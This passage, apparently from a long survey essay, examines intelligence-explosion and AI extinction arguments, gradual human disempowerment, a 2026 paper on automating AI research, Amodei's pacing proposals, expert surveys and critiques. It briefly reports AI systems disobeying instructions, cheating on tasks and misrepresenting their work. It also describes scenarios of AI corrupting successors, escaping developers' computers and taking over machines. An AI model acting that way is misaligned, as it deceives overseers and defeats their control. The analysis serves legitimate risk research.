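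AI could gradually make companies and governments less dependent on people. In the United States, about 60% of national output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of output. If AI did most work better and more cheaply, companies that kept their human staff would lose business to those that didn't. Workers would then lose the income that gives companies a reason to produce what workers want. A government that taxed AI companies instead of citizens would have less reason to listen to citizens.

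Even if no AI system disobeys anyone, attempts to repair one institution can put more strain on another. If the state supported everyone who had lost a job, people would depend on the state just as it stopped depending on them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more automation.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but have less and less influence, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and pays 60 in wages. Output grows to 1,000, but the share paid in wages falls to 6%, so workers still receive 60. If AI companies then bid up the price of land and energy fivefold, workers can buy only a fifth as much of both, and people could go hungry even though the economy is ten times larger.

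Extinction would require this to continue until nobody could live on what was left. Kulveit and colleagues say only that this could plausibly happen. They quote a much bolder estimate by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a further 50% probability to humanity gradually ceding control of the Earth to AI in a way that ends in extinction, through pollution, exhausted resources or war. In most of these cases, he expected the last people to die between 2040 and 2050. His figure is a personal guess, and the path to extinction has an obvious gap, because the people who owned the AI companies or commanded the armies would have the means and a strong motive to stop the process before it killed them too. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that owners who keep control in human hands lose out to competitors, so those people might have lost the means by the time they needed them.

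*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintended danger arising from many AI systems together. It therefore mainly proposes managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. Giving each system harmless goals would not be enough, because every system could do what its owner asked while people as a whole lost influence.

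In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios treat people as onlookers. They include feedback that makes things worse but little that would make things better, such as protests, strikes and new laws. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to get rules on the use of AI. The European Union's labour protections and the Chinese government's control of its economy could also lead to very different outcomes from those in the United States, which makes a worldwide and permanent loss of power look less likely.

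This objection is strongest where change is slow, since people need time to organise. But the history supports Jedlička's argument less than he needs it to. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived. Later workers got much of their bargaining power from employers' continued need for them, which AI might remove. Differences between countries may not last either if those that restrict AI become poorer and weaker than those that don't. Jedlička's main point still holds, because resistance can change the outcome without stopping the technology. He even suggests that people expecting a singularity could cause an upheaval before AI itself does.

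### Which premises each argument needs

The table compares the full singularity argument with three that can do without an explosion.

| Premise | Full singularity argument | Yudkowsky and Soares | Carlsmith | Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI comes to do AI research | Needed | Expected, but not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Progress explodes | Needed | Expected, but not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
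| AI can overpower humanity | Needed | Needed | Needed, though many systems may do it together | Replaced: people hand over power bit by bit |
| Its goals conflict with human survival | Needed | Needed | Weaker: its goals lead it to seek power over people | Replaced: institutions stop serving people |
| Nobody corrects it in time | Needed | Needed, at the first attempt | Needed, despite warnings | Needed, despite years of visible change |
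| Conclusion | Extinction | Extinction | Permanent loss of power and of humanity's potential | Permanent loss of power, possibly extinction |

The two arguments that depend least on speed also reach weaker conclusions. Yudkowsky and Soares still conclude that AI would cause human extinction, without requiring an intelligence explosion. But their argument requires a far more capable system than Carlsmith's does, and they have to explain why people would not stop its development if progress were slow.

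How much a person's estimate of extinction risk depends on an intelligence explosion can be calculated. Suppose someone gives an explosion a 20% chance, and puts the chance of extinction at 30% if it happens and 5% if it does not. The total is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%, and proof that no explosion was possible would reduce it to 5%. The same proof would change the estimate very little for someone who thinks AI would be almost equally dangerous at any speed.

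## How the thesis is used in public warnings, and how many experts accept it

Good wrote for other specialists, and Vinge mostly for science fiction readers. The argument reached a mass audience in May 2014, when the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote an article in the British newspaper *The Independent*. They said that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and might also be the last. They cited Good on machines that repeatedly improve their own design, and called an explosive transition possible. They gave no date or probability, and they did not explain why such machines would harm people, beyond saying that the long-term effect of AI depends on whether anyone can control it at all.

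Later appeals left out the intelligence explosion, which made them easier to sign. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Because the statement doesn't specify how AI might cause extinction, someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus could sign it as readily as someone who expects a superintelligence to take over. The signatures therefore show that many experts take the risk of extinction seriously, but not that they accept the singularity thesis.

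In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable. Its preamble lists fears ranging from economic obsolescence to extinction. The ban depends on how capable a system is, so it would also apply to a superintelligence that took fifty years to build. The institute discusses the intelligence explosion separately in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, which advises readers to be sceptical of predictions by company insiders, because companies gain from hype, but also reports that Hinton and Bengio think superintelligence could be as little as five years away.

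### The September 2026 paper

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, published on 28 September 2026, made the intelligence explosion central to public warnings again. Its more than 20 authors include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, Microsoft's Eric Horvitz and the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan's *The window for action may close* (2026).

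They define an intelligence explosion as AI speeding up AI progress so much that years of advances happen in months or less. They focus on the kind that needs only better software.

Some of their evidence comes from the companies' own figures on how much code and research AI produces. They add that the best systems now complete research tasks that take experts hours or days, up from a few seconds in 2023. If the trend since 2024 continues, by mid-2028 AI could complete projects that take several months. In one early demonstration, an automated system came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, though workshops can have lower standards than the main conference. They also acknowledge that AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that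 experienced researchers can complete.

One estimate of the size of an AI workforce starts from the roughly 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) that OpenAI's chips can generate in a day. In one set of tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours, so the chips could do the daily work of about 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. The estimate assumes that a system as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems.

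After full automation, AI progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. This estimate uses the average of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 in Jones's equation. With these values, each doubling in software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is more than ten times as fast after nine doublings, or 17 months.

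A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of discovery by 2.6, which is hard to believe if researchers sometimes duplicate one another's work. If λ is 1 and the returns to research are unchanged (r is about 1.39), the method gives 23 months. If r is 1.2, the lowest of the three central estimates, it gives 37 months. These periods are short, but the calculations require r to be above 1, which Ho and Whitfill's estimates leave uncertain. The authors call the evidence preliminary. They accept that AI has not yet made research productive enough to trigger an explosion, but think newer systems are probably approaching that point.

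They describe three dangers:

- **Society falls behind.** AI could speed up threats more than defences. It might help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time.
- **People lose control.** As they do less of the research, they could lose the expertise needed to find mistakes in it. AI systems with harmful goals could then corrupt their successors or spread beyond their developers' computers.
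- **Checks on power fail.** A state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and rivals might attack first to prevent this. A government that automated its work would also need fewer people's cooperation to seize more power.

The loss of checks on power is mainly a danger from people who use AI. The authors mention extinction only under loss of control, where they give "the marginalization or extinction of humanity" as the extreme case. They give no probability for it and refer to earlier publications instead of arguing for it. The paper therefore mainly supports the first two premises of the extinction argument and part of the fifth. It does little to show that AI systems would have goals incompatible with human survival.

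The paper also explains why the outcomes it warns about might not happen. AI could surpass people in mathematics or hacking long before it surpassed them in general. Slow experiments and supply chains could hold back new technology, AI could speed up safety research, and the spread of AI to many companies and countries could preserve checks on power. Some of the press coverage was less cautious. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, wrote that according to the paper, AI models that can automate their own improvement "will create" an explosion, but added later in the article that the paper treats this as far from certain.

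Their policy proposals do not depend on certainty that an explosion will happen. They want governments to consider requiring companies to report how much of their AI research is automated, how fast their algorithms are improving, and how they divide spending between people, experiments and AI researchers. Outside auditors could work inside the companies, as resident inspectors do at American nuclear plants. Governments could also limit how much AI capabilities rise in a given period, require some AI research to take place on isolated networks, and prepare ways to pause particular work in data centres. They warn that a government could abuse these powers, for example by slowing every company except a favoured one. They also want emergency plans prepared in advance, since an explosion would move faster than normal policymaking.

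### Amodei's essays and the speed limit

About two weeks before the paper appeared, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), for two reasons. First, he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. However, measurements that Anthropic published the same month found no sustained doubling of the pace. Second, he cited the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents that behaved as badly but was more capable could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

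Such a swarm could be dangerous without an intelligence explosion if its agents were somewhat more capable and had the same faults, though an explosion would make the danger more urgent. Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from models that weak. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he thought, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

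He proposed three steps:

1. Every leading AI company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei did not want a slowdown that let China overtake the United States, and he supported restrictions on selling China advanced chips. In *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down* (Das, 2026), the cryptographer Whitfield Diffie says that people who think they can control the speed of AI development are deluding themselves.

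In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". He still considered stopping AI development impractical and undesirable. As a first small step, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve future models.

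In December, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, judged Amodei's new offer to slow AI development almost worthless. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and criticised Amodei for proposing to slow down to 50 when the driver needed to stop. The new offer, he wrote, was closer to slowing down to 85.

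The mathematics of generation times supports much of his criticism. A 14-day wait sets a minimum generation time, which rules out growth to infinity but would still allow up to 26 generations a year if training were instantaneous. If each were 50% more capable than the last, capability would rise about 38,000-fold in a year. Older models could also keep doing research during the wait. But the wait, which Anthropic called an experiment, would give testers some time to look for harmful behaviour before a model began to influence its successors.

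The warnings ask for different things, and most can do without an explosion.

| Warning | What it asks for | Role of an intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Hawking and his co-authors, 2014 | More serious research on the risks | The main route to machines beyond human control |
| Extinction statement, 2023 | Global priority for reducing the risk | None |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | A ban until there is scientific agreement and public support | None |
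| Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors, 2026 | Reporting, ways to slow AI research, and emergency plans | Central |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Slower progress and outside evaluators | Makes an existing danger more urgent |

### Company thresholds and government responses

Before these appeals, AI companies had already included warning levels for automated AI research in their safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets a "High" level at which a model helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it is a superhuman research scientist or if, for several months, it lets the company improve its models by a generation in one-fifth of the time this took in 2024. OpenAI said it would halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

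Google DeepMind's 2025 framework includes a level at which AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a level at which AI could replace an entry-level researcher, and a higher one at which it dramatically accelerated progress.

These thresholds measure different things. A company short of chips might have AI systems that can do every researcher's job without progress becoming five times as fast. The threshold based on the pace of progress is closer to what people fear, but a company crosses it only after progress has sped up. Replacing researchers would be an earlier warning sign, but it is hard to test for, as Anthropic's reliance on a survey of 16 staff members showed. Companies also write these policies themselves and can change them.

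Governments have recognised the issue of AI systems building better AI but have not regulated it closely. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* lists a White House memorandum on national security and the European Union's AI Act among the documents that highlight it. Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors found that existing reporting rules, including those in California, New York and the European Union, either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify which figures companies must report. This gap is serious because companies use new systems for their own research before releasing them.

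The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September 2026, recommends steps similar to Amodei's outside evaluators. Amodei also welcomed an American agreement with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Neither measure limits how fast a company may automate its research.

### What surveys of experts have found

The number of famous signatories is weak evidence of how many experts accept the thesis, because people who disagree do not sign. Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about the argument that, if AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. Respondents rate how likely this argument is to be broadly correct.

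*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the results of the autumn 2023 survey. A little over half of those who answered the question gave the argument about an even chance or better of being correct, but fewer than a third called it likely or quite likely. The question covers all technological progress, so someone who expects only AI research to speed up could answer no. It also assumes that AI already does nearly all the research, and it does not mention extinction.

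The whole survey had 2,778 respondents, all of whom had published at leading AI venues. About 15% of those invited took part, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject. The answers also depended heavily on wording. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. A different group gave a median of 10% when the question specified that human inability to control AI would be the cause, even though extinction from one cause cannot be likelier than extinction from any cause.

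Dates for powerful AI varied even more. Researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Asked instead about every occupation, they gave an even chance by 2116. Writing AI programs does not necessarily make someone good at forecasting their effects on society, and most respondents had probably spent little time on the question.

In a small 2025 pilot, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast by 2029, a question closer to the singularity thesis. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions. Davidson and Houlden put the chance of compressing more than three years of progress into one much higher, at 60%, but their estimate applies only after AI has taken over the research. Someone who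 accepted both their 60% and the experts' 20% would be assuming about a one-in-three chance that AI takes over the research in time.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a larger panel in April and May 2026 about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that outperforms at least 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The institute has warned that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. These dates are for the arrival of AGI, so someone who chose 2050 could still expect an intelligence explosion a month later.

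Researchers close to the leading companies often expect faster change. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, gave a 60% or higher chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement. This forecast concerns the first premise, and such a system might still improve its successors too slowly for an explosion. Lermen (2026) cites interviews with 25 leading researchers in industry and universities, 20 of whom named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. Twenty-five people cannot represent the whole field, but the interviews show that researchers can worry about automation without agreeing that an explosion will follow.

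Part of the disagreement is about how to interpret the same facts. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, some observers see AI-assisted research as the early stages of Good's feedback loop, while others find it no more remarkable than the change from machine code to modern programming languages. Surveys can show how many experts hold each view, but measurements of the loop would be better evidence of who is right.

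### Ideology, interests and distraction

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres object to the ideas behind the warnings. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they group seven movements, including transhumanism, singularitarianism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace these movements to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. The biologist Julian Huxley, for example, led the British Eugenics Society and helped popularise the word "transhumanism". Gebru and Torres argue that the promise of an AI utopia and the fear of an AI apocalypse come from the same outlook, and that both encourage companies to build general systems while neglecting the people these systems already harm.

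The history may explain why some people find the singularity attractive and whose interests they overlook. It cannot show whether r is above 1 or whether an AI system would resist shutdown, and many who accept the argument have no connection to these movements. Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on the history. They argue that nobody can properly test a system for safety without a clear account of what it is for, which a system meant to do everything lacks. They conclude that developers should build systems with well-defined purposes, which is close to what people who fear superintelligence want.

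Other critics suspect commercial motives, because a warning that a product could end the world also advertises its power, and rules that a large company can afford may shut out smaller rivals. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Amodei called for slower progress while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Quartz read an earlier essay of his partly as a "positioning statement". In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, the blogger saanyaojha rejects the suspicion and sees Amodei as someone who feels obliged to describe what he thinks is coming.

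Outsiders cannot determine Amodei's motives. Commercial interest is a good reason to distrust a company's figures about its own research until outsiders have checked them, but it is a weaker objection to the argument as a whole, because Good, Vinge and Bostrom had no AI company to promote. Several of the September 2026 paper's authors have ties to AI companies, while others, including Hinton and Greaves, list only university and research institute affiliations. The paper also recommends reports and inspections that would make it harder for companies to exaggerate.

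In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religious studies scholar Robert Geraci found parallels between Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing and the hopes of Moravec and Kurzweil, such as escape from the body into a perfected world. People in the AI industry now also use the comparison with religion as a criticism. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) warned against thinking about AI risks in a "quasi-religious way" and criticized sensational voices for calling for extreme actions without enough evidence. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thezvi replied that the label attacked people more worried than Amodei without answering their arguments.

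A prediction can resemble a religious belief and still be true. The criticism has more force against people who keep moving the date of the singularity or treat every result as confirmation. The estimates of r and the 15% threshold are less open to it, because new measurements could count against them.

In March 2023, Gebru and three co-authors argued that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. They were replying to the open letter that asked for a pause in training advanced AI systems. They said the letter's focus on imagined powerful minds ignored the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies.

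Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. People remained much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

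This is good evidence against the idea that readers have a fixed amount of worry to divide between dangers. It is weaker evidence about governments and research funders, because these institutions have limited time and money and the experiments did not measure what they chose to work on. Some measures could help with both kinds of danger. For example, an inspector inside an AI company could look for dangerous automated research as well as security failures that already affect the public.
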